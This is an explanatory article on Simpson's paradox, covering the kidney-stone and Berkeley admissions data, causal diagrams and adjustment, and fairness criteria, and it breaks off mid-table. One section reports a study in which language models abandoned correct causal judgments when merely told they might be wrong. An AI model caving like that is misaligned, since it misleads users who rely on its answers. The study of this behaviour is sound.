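# Simpson's paradox and why proxies fail in AI systems

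## How can a relation hold in every group and reverse in the total?

Simpson's paradox occurs when two variables show one association inside every group of a population and the opposite association, or none, in the population as a whole. An association is a statistical relation between two variables, such as a higher success rate among treated patients, and does not imply that one causes the other. The paradox surprises most people who meet it, but it breaks no rule of arithmetic or probability. It matters wherever someone has to act on a rate computed over a mixed set of cases. People who build AI systems often have to do this, because they train and judge the systems by proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they want, and check those proxies on a particular mix of cases.

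The standard medical example is about kidney stones. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, compared several ways of removing them, and counted a treatment as successful if after three months the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm. Open surgery (treatment A below) succeeded in 273 of 350 patients. Percutaneous nephrolithotomy (treatment B), a keyhole operation through a small incision in the skin, succeeded in 289 of 350. On these totals B is ahead by almost five percentage points. Léon Bottou's web essay *Confounding* gives the same patients divided by the size of their stones:

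| | Treatment A (open surgery) | Treatment B (keyhole surgery) |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A does better on both small and large stones but worse overall. The bottom row shows the pooled figures, computed over everyone. The two rows above show the group figures, computed separately for each value of a third variable, here stone size.

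### Averages with different weights

The relation reverses in the total because doctors gave the two treatments to different mixes of patients. Bottou explains that open surgery, treatment A, is the more invasive procedure, and that doctors tried to avoid it except for patients with very large stones. Large stones are harder to treat by either method, and they made up 263 of A's 350 cases but only 80 of B's. A's total therefore consists mostly of hard cases, while B's consists mostly of easy ones.

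The law of total probability makes this exact. Write P(success | A) for the success rate among patients who had treatment A, and P(small | A) for the share of those patients whose stones were small. Then:

P(success | A) = P(success | A, small) × P(small | A) + P(success | A, large) × P(large | A)

The same equation holds for B. With the numbers filled in:

A: 0.931 × 0.249 + 0.730 × 0.751 = 0.780

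B: 0.867 × 0.771 + 0.688 × 0.229 = 0.826

Each pooled rate is an average of the two group rates, weighted by the shares of small and large stones among that treatment's patients. A has the higher rate in both groups, but its average puts three quarters of the weight on its lower rate, while B's puts three quarters on its higher rate. *Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (2014) credits the statistician Colin Blyth with pointing out in 1972 that the reversal happens because the two averages use different weights.

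The reversal can happen with any average, not just success rates. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* retells an example from the demographer Nathan Keyfitz about family size in Canada in the early 1970s. French-speaking families had more children on average than English-speaking ones both in Quebec (1.80 against 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 against 1.97). But in Canada as a whole, English-speaking families had more (1.95 against 1.85). This happened because families of both languages were smaller in Quebec, where 85.3% of the French-speaking families lived but only 6.1% of the English-speaking ones.

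The example that gave the paradox its name is milder. The British statistician Edward Simpson published it in 1951, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) sets it out as a trial of a medical treatment on 52 people:

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Men recovering | 8 of 13 (62%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Women recovering | 12 of 27 (44%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| Everyone recovering | 20 of 40 (50%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |

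Treated men did better than untreated men, and treated women did better than untreated women, but the overall recovery rate was the same with or without treatment. The association disappears in the total rather than reversing. The cause is the same as in the kidney data. Men recovered more often than women with or without treatment, and they made up about a third of the treated group but more than half of the untreated group. Simpson's numbers are an illustration and could not support a medical conclusion, since one more recovery among the five untreated women would raise their rate to 60%, above that of the treated women.

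### Three forms of the effect

Statisticians have used the name "Simpson's paradox" for several related patterns, which differ in how much the relation has to change between the groups and the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy orders them from narrowest to broadest.

The narrowest case is Yule's association paradox, named after the statistician Udny Yule, in which two variables have no association within any group but are associated when the groups are pooled. For example, people who sleep in their clothes wake up with headaches more often, but this association disappears among people who drank the same amount the night before.

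An association reversal, or Simpson's reversal, is an association that has one sign in every group and the opposite sign, or none, in the pooled data. Both the kidney stones and Simpson's table are examples. Authors disagree about how to treat ties. In *Simpson's Paradox*, Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021) proved that two groups and their total can show all 27 combinations of "higher", "equal" and "lower". They count four of these as the paradox, those in which both groups show a clear preference in the same direction and the total does not. Simpson's table qualifies as a "weak" case. Blyth's 1972 definition requires a strict reversal in the total, so it excludes the table that Simpson published. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a broader definition that also includes cases where the groups show no association but the total does, which makes Yule's form a special case of reversal.

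The most general form is the amalgamation paradox, in which the pooled association is stronger than in any group, or weaker than in any group, even if its sign stays the same. For example, a treatment might raise the success rate from 80% to 90% in easy cases and from 30% to 40% in hard ones. If four fifths of the treated cases are easy and four fifths of the untreated cases are hard, the pooled success rates are 80% with treatment and 40% without it. The treatment's advantage is ten points in each group but forty points in the total. An analyst who looks only for changes of sign would miss this overstatement.

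### What a reversal requires

With two groups, a reversal requires the third variable to be associated with both of the other variables. The statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick stated this condition in 1981, and Yashaswini Mittal later extended it. Stone size meets the condition in the kidney data, because treatment succeeded for 88% of patients with small stones and 72% of patients with large stones, and patients with small stones mostly received treatment B. The treatment that is worse within each group must also be over-represented in the group with the higher success rate.

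Whether the relation reverses also depends on how strong the associations are. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* measures the three associations in the kidney data with the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no variables. It is 0.06 between treatment and outcome, 0.20 between stone size and outcome, and 0.52 between treatment and stone size. Adding stone size to a linear regression of outcome on treatment flips the sign of the treatment's coefficient because the product of the last two numbers, about 0.10, is larger than 0.06.

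A reversal also requires both rates in one group to be higher than both rates in the other, as Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan (2024) show in *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle*. In the kidney data, the large-stone rates are 69% and 73%, and the small-stone rates are 87% and 93%. The condition is necessary because a weighted average always stays within the range of the numbers that go into it. If A's worst group rate were higher than B's best, no mix of patients could put B ahead in the total. When the rates meet the condition, some choice of group sizes will always produce a reversal.

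It follows that balancing the groups rules a reversal out. If small stones make up the same share w of the patients under both treatments, the two averages have the same weights, and subtracting one from the other gives:

pooled difference = w × (difference for small stones) + (1 − w) × (difference for large stones)

An average of two positive numbers is positive. Across all 700 patients, 51% had small stones. With that mix under both treatments, and the group rates as they were, A would have succeeded in about 83% of cases and B in about 78%, which is almost exactly the published totals with the labels exchanged. Random assignment of patients produces this balance approximately in a large trial. (Whether the balanced comparison is also the right one to act on depends on what causes what, which the table alone cannot settle.)

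Even when groups are balanced, some measures of association can still show the weaker, amalgamation form of the effect. The most important in practice is the odds ratio, which medical researchers use often. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, and the odds ratio divides the odds under one treatment by the odds under the other. Suppose two groups each have 100 treated and 100 untreated people. In one group 90 of the treated and 50 of the untreated succeed, so the odds are 9 and 1 and the odds ratio is 9. In the other group 50 and 10 succeed, and the odds ratio is again 9. Pooling gives 140 successes of 200 against 60 of 200, and the odds ratio falls to about 5.4, even though the difference in success rates is 40 points in each group and in the total, as the formula above requires. Statisticians call this behaviour of the odds ratio non-collapsibility.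 When the groups are balanced, it cannot turn a positive association into a negative one, but it can make the pooled effect look weaker than the effect in every group.

### Who found it, and how often it occurs

Karl Pearson and colleagues in 1899, and Yule in 1903, described how mixing groups can produce an association that the groups themselves do not show. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) identifies the first published change of sign as an example in a 1934 logic textbook by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox*, they presented tuberculosis death rates for Richmond and New York as an exercise, asking whether it followed that the disease caused greater mortality in Richmond and whether the two populations were comparable. They did not supply the answers. Simpson's 1951 paper discussed how to interpret such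 tables, and Blyth called the effect a paradox in 1972.

One way to estimate how common reversals are is to generate tables at random. A table with two treatments, two outcomes and two groups has eight cells, whose probabilities add up to one. If every such set of eight probabilities is equally likely, the probability of a reversal is exactly 1 in 60. *Association and Simpson conversion in 2 × 2 × 2 contingency tables* (2018) attributes this result to a paper by Pavlides and Perlman, with a proof by Hadjicostas. The probability depends on the distribution used to generate the tables. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan report about 1.7% for the uniform distribution, and about 2.7% and 4.3% for two others that favour more lopsided tables.

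Analysts may find reversals more or less often than they occur in random tables, because real data are not random and analysts usually look at more than one table. A survey with dozens of questions offers thousands of ways to choose two variables and a third to split them by. Allen Downey's blog post *In Search Of* (2021) reports a reversal found by such a search in the General Social Survey of American attitudes. As people's confidence in the press declines, approval of premarital sex declines slightly overall but rises slightly within each political group. Downey doubts that this means much, since most of the trends are not statistically significant. When two variables are unrelated, the trend in each group is about equally likely to be positive or negative, so the trends in three groups will all have the same sign about one time in four.

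Yang, Pei and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such reversals in *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox in Multidimensional Data*. In one of their examples, from Irish loan applications, loans for moving house had a higher approval rate overall than loans for buying one (22.2% against 20.0%), but did not have a higher rate in any of five regions. An earlier version of the paper, *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025), lists the number of reversals the algorithm found in four public datasets, including 3,880 in census records with 8 attributes and 1,464,250 in health records covering 35 attributes of 253,681 people.

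The algorithm behind those counts searches subsets of the data as well as the whole, and it accepts ties in some groups (in the region of Leinster, both kinds of loan had a 50% approval rate). Depending on the dataset, between 20.3% and 47.8% of the reversals it found were redundant, meaning that the same records also appeared under another description, for example because two attributes divide people in the same way. The counts do not contradict the figure of 1 in 60, because they come without the number of comparisons the algorithm tried. They do show that someone who looks for a reversal in data with many attributes can expect to find one, though many will be fragile. When Yang and colleagues flipped 5% of the outcomes at random, the reversals that rested on more records survived more often. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay proved that a reversal can also appear, vanish and return indefinitely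 as records accumulate.

### From associations to proxies

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the goal they care about, usually because the goal is slow, expensive or impossible to measure directly. A school may use test scores in place of understanding, and a company may use users' ratings of a chatbot's answers in place of the answers' usefulness.

People usually trust a proxy because, in cases where both it and the goal were known, the goal tended to be high when the proxy was high. That association was measured in one population, with its particular mix of easy and hard cases, and it is often a pooled figure. In the kidney data, the pooled figure favoured B while both group figures favoured A. A different mix of patients would have reversed the total without changing how well either treatment worked on either kind of stone. An association between a proxy and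 its goal can depend on the mix of cases in the same way.

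## When the total and the groups disagree, which should be believed?

No calculation on the table can settle this. The answer depends on how the third variable is connected with the treatment and the outcome, and the same numbers can fit different connections. Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, showed this by telling two stories about one set of figures. There are 80 cases, half of them treated:

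| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Second group | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Everyone | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

In one story the cases are patients, the first group is men and the second is women. Treatment looks better overall but worse for each sex. Lindley and Novick suggest that the doctor distrusted the treatment and hesitated to give it to women, who recovered much less often than men whether or not they were treated, so most of the treated patients were men. If men and women each made up half of the patients under both options, 40% would recover with treatment and 50% without. The doctor should act on the group figures even when a patient's sex is unknown, because the patient is still either a man or a woman and is better off untreated in both cases.

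In the other story, the treated and untreated patients become white and black varieties of a plant, recovery becomes a high yield, and the groups are tall and short plants. Here the farmer should plant the white variety, because growing tall is part of how it produces its higher yield. Pearl gives a medical version in which the third variable is blood pressure after treatment. With the numbers above, 30 of the 40 treated patients end up with normal blood pressure, compared with 10 of the 40 untreated, and patients with normal blood pressure recover far more often. Among patients with the same blood pressure, the treated have a recovery rate ten percentage points lower, perhaps because of a side effect. But the doctor can only choose whether to treat, and treating raises the overall recovery rate from 40% to 50%. The doctor should therefore use the pooled figures, provided that the treated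 and untreated patients were alike before treatment.

Lindley and Novick avoided the word "cause" because they thought it lacked a good definition. They relied instead on exchangeability, the judgement that a new case is interchangeable with some of the cases in the data. A new plant of the white variety is interchangeable with all earlier plants of that variety, whereas a new patient is interchangeable only with patients of the same sex who had the same treatment. Pearl replies that causal knowledge guides this judgement, since everyone knows that a treatment cannot change a patient's sex but that a plant's variety can change its height.

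### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Pearl's method begins with a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. In the patients' story, sex is a confounder, a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so it has arrows to treatment and to recovery. Blood pressure is a mediator, a variable through which the cause acts on the outcome, so it lies on the path from treatment to recovery.

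A collider is a variable that two others both influence. Holding it fixed can create an association between its causes even if they are unrelated. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and reports that at least one landed tails. The tosses were independent, but given the report, each result helps predict the other. If the first coin shows heads, the second must show tails, but if the first shows tails, the second could show either.

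Simpson's 1951 paper contains an example of this kind as well as the medical table. Two features of the faces in a pack of cards were unrelated across the whole pack, but became associated when Simpson separated the cards with paint on them from those without. Whether a card had paint on it depended on both features. Simpson judged that the combined table gave the "sensible answer" for the cards and the separate tables gave it for the patients, but he did not explain the difference in terms of cause and effect.

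A doctor needs to know the recovery rate that would follow if someone set the treatment independently of its usual causes. Setting the treatment this way is called an intervention, written do(treatment). The rate after an intervention, P(recovery | do(treatment)), can differ from P(recovery | treatment), the rate among patients who happened to be treated, because the reasons for treating someone may also affect recovery. In the diagram, an intervention removes every arrow that points into the treatment. A randomised trial does the same in practice, since chance decides who gets the treatment.

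### The back-door criterion

Pearl's back-door criterion is a test for which variables an analyst must hold fixed to read the effect of an intervention from ordinary observed data. It works on paths, which are chains of arrows connecting the treatment X with the outcome Y, whichever way the arrows point. A path that follows the arrows from X to Y carries an effect of X. A path that starts with an arrow pointing into X is a back-door path, and any association it carries is not an effect of X. The test goes as follows:

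1. Draw the diagram, including any important variables that nobody measured.
2. List every back-door path between X and Y.
3. Set aside the paths that contain a collider. A collider blocks its path as long as the analyst holds fixed neither the collider nor anything it influences.
4. Find a set of variables Z that blocks the remaining paths. Holding fixed any variable on a path that is not a collider there will block it.
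5. Check that Z contains nothing that X influences, and that holding Z fixed has not reopened a path through a collider.

The patients' story has one back-door path, treatment ← sex → recovery, and holding sex fixed blocks it. In the blood pressure story, no arrow points into the treatment, so there is no back-door path to block, and holding blood pressure fixed would remove part of the effect the doctor wants to measure.

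When a set Z passes the test, the adjustment formula gives the effect of the intervention:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) × P(Z), summed over the values of Z

The analyst averages the groups' outcome rates, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. The ordinary pooled rate instead weights each group by its share of the cases that received X.

For the kidney stones, assume that stone size is the only confounder. The formula then gives both treatments the same mix of stones, 51% small and 49% large:

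A (open surgery): 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833

B (keyhole surgery): 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779

Under that assumption, these are the success rates we would expect from each operation if every patient had it, so open surgery is the better choice despite its lower raw rate. The assumption would fail if surgeons also avoided operating on frail patients and frailty made success less likely. Another back-door path would then stay open, and neither the pooled figures nor the figures by stone size would give the true effect.

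### Why splitting further is not always safer

Splitting data into finer groups can make correct figures wrong. Pearl gives a diagram with five additional variables, Z1 to Z5, in which the figures alternate between right and wrong as the analyst splits the data by one variable after another. At the start, a single back-door path is open, X ← Z1 → Z3 → Y. Splitting by Z1 blocks it, so the figures within the groups are right. Z2 is a collider on a different path, so splitting by Z2 as well opens that path and makes the figures wrong. Adding Z3 blocks the path again. The pattern continues through Z4 and Z5, and with suitable numbers the association changes sign at every step.

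Pearl also describes an imaginary study in which students who smoke get higher grades than nonsmokers overall, lower grades within every age group, and higher grades again within every combination of age and parents' income. Someone who knew only the numbers would have no reason to stop at one split rather than another.

Splitting only on variables measured before treatment does not remove the problem either. Suppose anxious people are more likely to see a specialist and to ask for a certain treatment, and people with a family history of the disease are more likely to see a specialist and less likely to recover. The visit comes before the treatment and affects neither the treatment nor recovery, but it is still a collider because anxiety and family history both affect it. Comparing only patients who saw a specialist would make anxiety and family history associated, and through them treatment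 and recovery.

### When a reversal of effects is impossible

Many people feel that a drug cannot be bad for men, bad for women and good for people. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016) gives the theorem that supports this feeling. If an action raises the probability of an outcome in every group, it also raises it in the whole population, provided that the action does not change the groups' relative sizes. Each group then has the same weight with and without the action, so the effect cannot reverse in the total. A drug does not change anyone's sex, so its effect cannot reverse when men and women are combined, although its association with the outcome can.

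The theorem corrects an older principle of the statistician Leonard Savage. In his example, a businessman is deciding whether to buy a property before an election. If he would buy knowing that the Democrat will win, and would also buy knowing that the Republican will win, he should buy without knowing who will win. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey found a counterexample, in which buying makes a Democratic victory more likely and the businessman thinks the Democrat would be a disastrous mayor. Buying before the election can then be a mistake, even though buying afterward would be a good deal whoever wins.

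Jeffrey's remedy was to require that the act and the event be statistically independent. Pearl considers this too strict, because it would exclude data in which patients choose their own treatment. The act only needs to have no influence on the event. In the kidney data, for example, treatment is associated with stone size but does not change it.

When an action changes the sizes of the groups, every group average can move one way while the total moves the other. The average verbal score on the SAT, an American college admission test, rose from 501 in 1992 to 516 in 2002, but the average fell in every band of high-school grades, for example from 619 to 607 among A+ students and from 434 to 424 among C students. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to grade inflation. As schools gave higher grades, each band lost its best students to the band above. Students were not getting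 worse, and someone studying the scores over time should use the pooled figures.

### Has the paradox been resolved?

Pearl declared the paradox "resolved" in the 2014 paper that sets out the back-door analysis. His claim covers both what to do about a reversal and why reversals surprise people, but the evidence is stronger for one than for the other.

Pearl proposes a check by simulation. One person builds an artificial population from a causal diagram, with numbers chosen to produce a reversal, and tells a second person only the story behind it. The second person draws a diagram from the story and predicts whether the pooled or the group figures are right. The first person then tests the prediction by simulating a randomised trial on the population. If the second person's diagram is correct and the third variable is enough to block the back-door paths, the prediction will be right whatever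 the numbers, because it follows mathematically from the diagram. The method does not provide the diagram, and the data often cannot either, because the diagrams for sex and for blood pressure can generate exactly the same tables.

The analyst must also decide whether the direct effect or the total effect matters. In an example from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, birth control pills promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood, but also prevent pregnancy, which itself promotes clots. The pill can therefore raise the risk among women with the same pregnancy status and lower it overall. S. Memetea argued in a 2015 doctoral thesis that the paradox is not fully resolved until the analyst knows which effect to study. Pearl replied in his 2016 blog post *The riddle that would not die* that investigators usually know what their research question is, and that the paradox is resolved apart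 from that choice. Separating the two questions is reasonable, but the method still doesn't tell the analyst which effect to study. That choice is contested, for instance, when an applicant's sex affects admission through their choice of department.

The economist Aris Spanos raises a different objection, tracing many textbook reversals to statistical models whose assumptions do not fit the data. In one of his examples, a regression of education on income has a negative slope for everyone together but positive slopes for men and for women. Spanos argues that the single regression is invalid because the two sexes have different averages. Pearl replies that relabelling "sex" as "blood pressure" changes the right decision but cannot change whether the same numbers are valid. That reply is convincing for Lindley and Novick's table. Checking a model's assumptions is still worthwhile, but it cannot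 show which of the two stories applies.

Dong, Cai and Zhao, in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*, accept that causal analysis is often needed but describe reversals that do not come from confounding:

- **Chance.** Selfish animals have more offspring than altruistic ones in each of two groups (4 against 3, and 2 against 1), but fewer overall (2.4 against 2.6), because most altruists happen to live in the more fertile group. Small founding populations can differ this much by luck.
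- **Badly chosen variables.** Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds with opposite effects on heart disease. In an invented dataset it is unrelated to heart disease overall, yet positively related to it at both high and low levels of one kind.
- **Cases that affect each other.** American children's heights and Chinese children's mathematics scores are unrelated in any one year. Over six years they rise together, because each child's height and knowledge build on the previous year's.

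The animal example is a weaker objection to Pearl's position than the other two. Comparing animals within each group still gives the right answer, even though chance produced the imbalance. In the cholesterol example, no split of the data helps until the analyst replaces total cholesterol with its two components, and the children's data need a separate variable for each year. Pearl's rule therefore works once someone has chosen suitable variables and drawn a correct diagram, so it does not completely resolve the paradox.

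### Why people are surprised

Pearl's explanation of the surprise is that people read associations as effects, and for effects the reversal really is impossible if the action leaves the groups alone. Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and colleagues think the error is about ratios and has nothing to do with causes. Their example uses two bags of marbles:

| Share of red marbles | Bag 1 | Bag 2 | Both bags |
|---|---|---|---|
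| Big marbles | 180 of 200 (90%) | 100 of 300 (33%) | 280 of 500 (56%) |
| Small marbles | 480 of 600 (80%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 490 of 700 (70%) |

Big marbles are more often red than small ones in each bag, but less often red when the bags are combined. People find this surprising even though nobody thinks size causes colour. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also asked university students whether a ratio that is larger than another in both groups must also be larger in the total. Only 12% correctly answered that the group ratios alone are not enough to tell.

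Dong and colleagues reply that the chance of marbles being distributed this unevenly by luck is below one in a million. If someone had sorted them by size and colour, the bag would be a collider and the example would have a causal structure after all. This argument shows that such tables are rare without a cause, but does not explain why people misjudge them. Pearl replies that people soon get used to oddities of arithmetic, while this one has puzzled statisticians for a century. The 12% figure is consistent with both views, since people who habitually think in terms of causes might do so even when the question is about ratios.

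The philosopher Branden Fitelson proposes a third explanation, that "treatment helps women" has two meanings and people do not notice which one they are using. It can mean that treated women recover more often than untreated women, or that treated women recover more often than everyone else. In Simpson's original table, the first statement is true (44% against 40%) and the second is false, because 14 of the 25 other people recovered (56%). A reversal is impossible under the second meaning, because if treated men and treated women each did better than everyone else, the treated as a whole would have to do better than the untreated. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats the choice between these explanations as an open empirical question. It cites experiments in which people handled the third variable badly even with clear hints, and others in which statistical training or a causal model helped.

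### Testing language models

Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, tested language models on 454 short scenarios, 12% of which involve Simpson's paradox. Chang reports no separate score for these. The closest result is for the 304 questions about interventions, which cover Simpson's paradox, confounding, colliders and other traps. The models had to judge whether a piece of causal reasoning was valid or flawed. Chang then told them that their answer might be wrong, whether or not it was, and asked them to think again.

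| Model | Correct at first | Correct after the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 98.0% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 87.2% |

The five models, which newer ones have since replaced, gave mostly good first answers, but several changed them too easily when challenged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned 75% of its correct answers and all of its wrong ones, which suggests that it was reacting to the challenge rather than rechecking the reasoning.

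The scores also depend on whether the answer key is right. In Chang's sample question on Simpson's paradox, Department A admits a smaller share of applicants than Department B overall, but a larger share of both science and humanities applicants. The question is whether A is less fair. The answer in the key is no, with a recommendation to compare the departments within each pool of applicants. Rejecting the charge of unfairness is justified, because the overall rates alone do not establish it. But recommending the group figures requires a causal assumption that the scenario does not state. If Department A assigned applicants to the pools itself and placed many in the one with the lower admission rate, the pool would be a mediator, and comparisons within pools would hide part of how A treats its applicants.

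Chang's annotators recorded a causal structure for each scenario, but the basic prompt gives the model only the scenario and lets it answer only "valid" or "flawed". A model that correctly inferred that the answer depends on the causal diagram could not report this. Two other benchmarks offer possible remedies. *CausalT5k* (2026), a larger collection that includes Chang's scenarios, has items whose correct response is to decline to judge and name the missing information. *CausalFlip* (2026) includes questions built on opposite causal structures. For Simpson's paradox, that design would present Lindley and Novick's table once with sex as the third variable and once with blood pressure. A model that had only learned to choose the group figures would get the blood pressure version wrong.

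## What does the Berkeley admissions case show about discrimination and fair algorithms?

The Berkeley case shows that a university can admit women at a much lower rate than men even if no department treats them worse. It does not prove that every department treated them equally, and it leaves open whether a gap that arises from applicants' choice of department is fair. Researchers on algorithmic fairness often discuss the case because anyone who checks an automated decision for discrimination has to answer the same questions.

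### The 1975 study

*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) examined 12,763 applications for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley, in fall 1973. Berkeley admitted 3,738 of 8,442 men (44%) and 1,494 of 4,321 women (35%). If both sexes had been equally likely to get in, 277 more women would have been admitted, a difference far too large to explain by chance.

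Departments make most admission decisions, so Bickel and colleagues looked for the ones responsible. They excluded 16 of the 101 departments because these had no female applicants or had rejected nobody. Of the other 85, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26, and six admitted significantly fewer men, with a combined shortfall of 64. A difference counts as significant here if chance would produce one that large less than one time in twenty, so chance alone would produce about four among 85 departments.

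The explanation lay in where people applied. Women made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English but only 2% of those to mechanical engineering, and the departments that attracted many women tended to be harder to get into. Bickel and colleagues illustrated the mechanism with two invented departments, "machismatics" and "social warfare":

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
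| Machismatics | 200 of 400 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Social warfare | 50 of 150 (33%) | 150 of 450 (33%) |
| Both departments | 250 of 550 (45%) | 250 of 650 (38%) |

Each department treats men and women alike, but most men apply to the one that is easier to get into and most women to the harder one. This is Yule's form of the paradox, since the gap in admission rates appears only when the departments are combined.

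Bickel and colleagues then recalculated how many women Berkeley should have admitted. They multiplied the number of women who applied to each department by that department's overall admission rate and added up the results. Berkeley had admitted 1,493 women, 60 more than the expected 1,433. Chance would produce a difference that large, in either direction, about 3 times in 1,000. The same calculation for each year from 1969 to 1972 gave no significant difference.

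### The six largest departments

Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, a textbook extract with the same title as the paper, give figures for the six largest departments, which received over a third of the applications:

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62% of 825 | 82% of 108 |
| B | 63% of 560 | 68% of 25 |
| C | 37% of 325 | 34% of 593 |
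| D | 33% of 417 | 35% of 375 |
| E | 28% of 191 | 24% of 393 |
| F | 6% of 373 | 7% of 341 |
| All six | 45% of 2,691 | 30% of 1,835 |

The gap between men's and women's average admission rates changes direction when both sexes are given the same mix of departments. Freedman and colleagues weight each department's rates by its total number of applicants, which gives 39% for men and 43% for women. Departments C and E admitted men at a higher rate than women, so the table is not a strict reversal, although textbooks use the case as the standard example of Simpson's paradox.

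Women's four-point lead comes almost entirely from department A, where only 108 women applied. Without department A, the same calculation gives about 33% for both sexes. If each department is instead weighted by its number of female applicants, both rates are about 30%. The figures therefore only weakly support the idea that these departments favoured women overall, but the original 15-point gap disappears under all of these weightings.

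### What the authors concluded

Bickel and colleagues judged the admissions committees "quite fair on the whole", but did not rule out individual cases of prejudice. Their comparison assumes that the men and women applying to a given field were equally qualified, which they considered too difficult to test.

They also warned that their campus-wide measure could hide opposite biases in different departments. Suppose machismatics had admitted 250 men and 50 women, and social warfare 200 women and no men. Machismatics would have admitted 50 too few women and social warfare 50 too many, so the measure would be zero.

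Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell did not conclude that women had the same opportunities as men. They wrote that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" into fields that were more crowded, had less money and often led to worse jobs. Mathematics was part of the reason, because departments that required more of it tended to admit a larger share of their applicants. Students who had not studied enough mathematics had to compete for places in the more crowded fields.

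### What holding the department fixed can show

An applicant's sex can influence which department they choose, and the department influences their chance of admission, so department is a mediator. (Freedman and colleagues write that choice of major "confounded" the effect of sex, but a confounder would have to influence the applicant's sex.) Sex can also affect admission directly, if a committee treats men and women differently. The pooled gap combines the two paths. Comparing men and women within a department removes the path through department choice, so it shows only whether sex had a direct effect.

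Even that answer may be wrong. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, recount an objection that the statistician William Kruskal raised in an exchange with Bickel published in 1977. Kruskal pointed out that another factor, such as state of residence, might influence both which department an applicant chose and whether they were admitted. Department would then be a collider, because both sex and residence would affect it. Men and women within a department could differ in residence even if men and women applicants overall did not.

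The following invented figures show how this could hide discrimination:

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Department 1, in-state applicants | 20 of 25 (80%) | 45 of 75 (60%) |
| Department 1, out-of-state applicants | 30 of 75 (40%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Department 1, everyone | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Department 2, in-state applicants | 30 of 75 (40%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
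| Department 2, out-of-state applicants | 20 of 25 (80%) | 45 of 75 (60%) |
| Department 2, everyone | 50 of 100 (50%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

Both departments admit half of the men and half of the women, so an analyst without data on residence would find no sign of bias. But in each department, a woman's chance of admission is 20 percentage points lower than that of a man from the same place. The department totals hide this because most women apply to the department that favours applicants from where they live, while most men apply to the other one. With other numbers, a hidden cause could create a gap between men's and women's admission rates in departments that ignore sex.

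### Testing for a direct effect when there may be a hidden cause

Bhadane and colleagues developed a test that allows for a hidden cause of both department choice and admission. It still assumes that nothing hidden influences both an applicant's sex and the other variables. If sex has no direct effect, the following must hold for every department d, and also with the sexes exchanged:

P(applies to d and gets in | woman) + P(applies to d and fails | man) ≤ 1

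Without a direct effect, whether d would accept a particular person does not depend on their sex. Every woman who applied to d and got in is someone d would accept, and every man who applied and was rejected is someone d would reject. Because sex is unrelated to the hidden traits, d would accept the same share of men and women. The two probabilities therefore cannot add up to more than one.

Bhadane and colleagues also proved the converse, that any data satisfying these inequalities could have come from a process in which sex had no direct effect. They applied the test to the six largest Berkeley departments. To allow for chance, they drew a million sets of probabilities that were plausible given the data, and every set satisfied the inequalities. They concluded that the fairness of admissions is "undecidable" from these data, which could have arisen with or without a direct effect.

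The test could not have detected discrimination here, so this result is not evidence that the committees were fair. The largest sum in the Berkeley data is about 0.26, for department C. If that department had admitted all 325 men and rejected all 593 women who applied to it, the sum would have been only 0.44, because 12% of the men and 32% of the women applied there. No other department could have reached 0.44. Only further information, such as applicants' residence or qualifications, could narrow the range of explanations.

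The conclusion can also depend on what we assume about hidden causes. Bhadane and colleagues examined 5,239 PhD students at a Dutch university, which awarded the distinction *cum laude* to 6.57% of the men and 3.68% of the women. Unlike the Berkeley gap, this one remained when they compared students in the same field. The data imply a direct effect of sex if no hidden cause affects both field and distinction, but if such a cause may exist, whether sex has a direct effect is again undecidable.

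### Four criteria for a fair algorithm

Someone who builds an algorithm to select applicants must decide what it means for the algorithm to be fair. Four common criteria give different answers for Berkeley, mainly because they treat the path through department differently:

| Criterion | What it requires | Does Berkeley meet it? | Is the path through department acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Equal admission rates overall | No (44% against 35%) | No |
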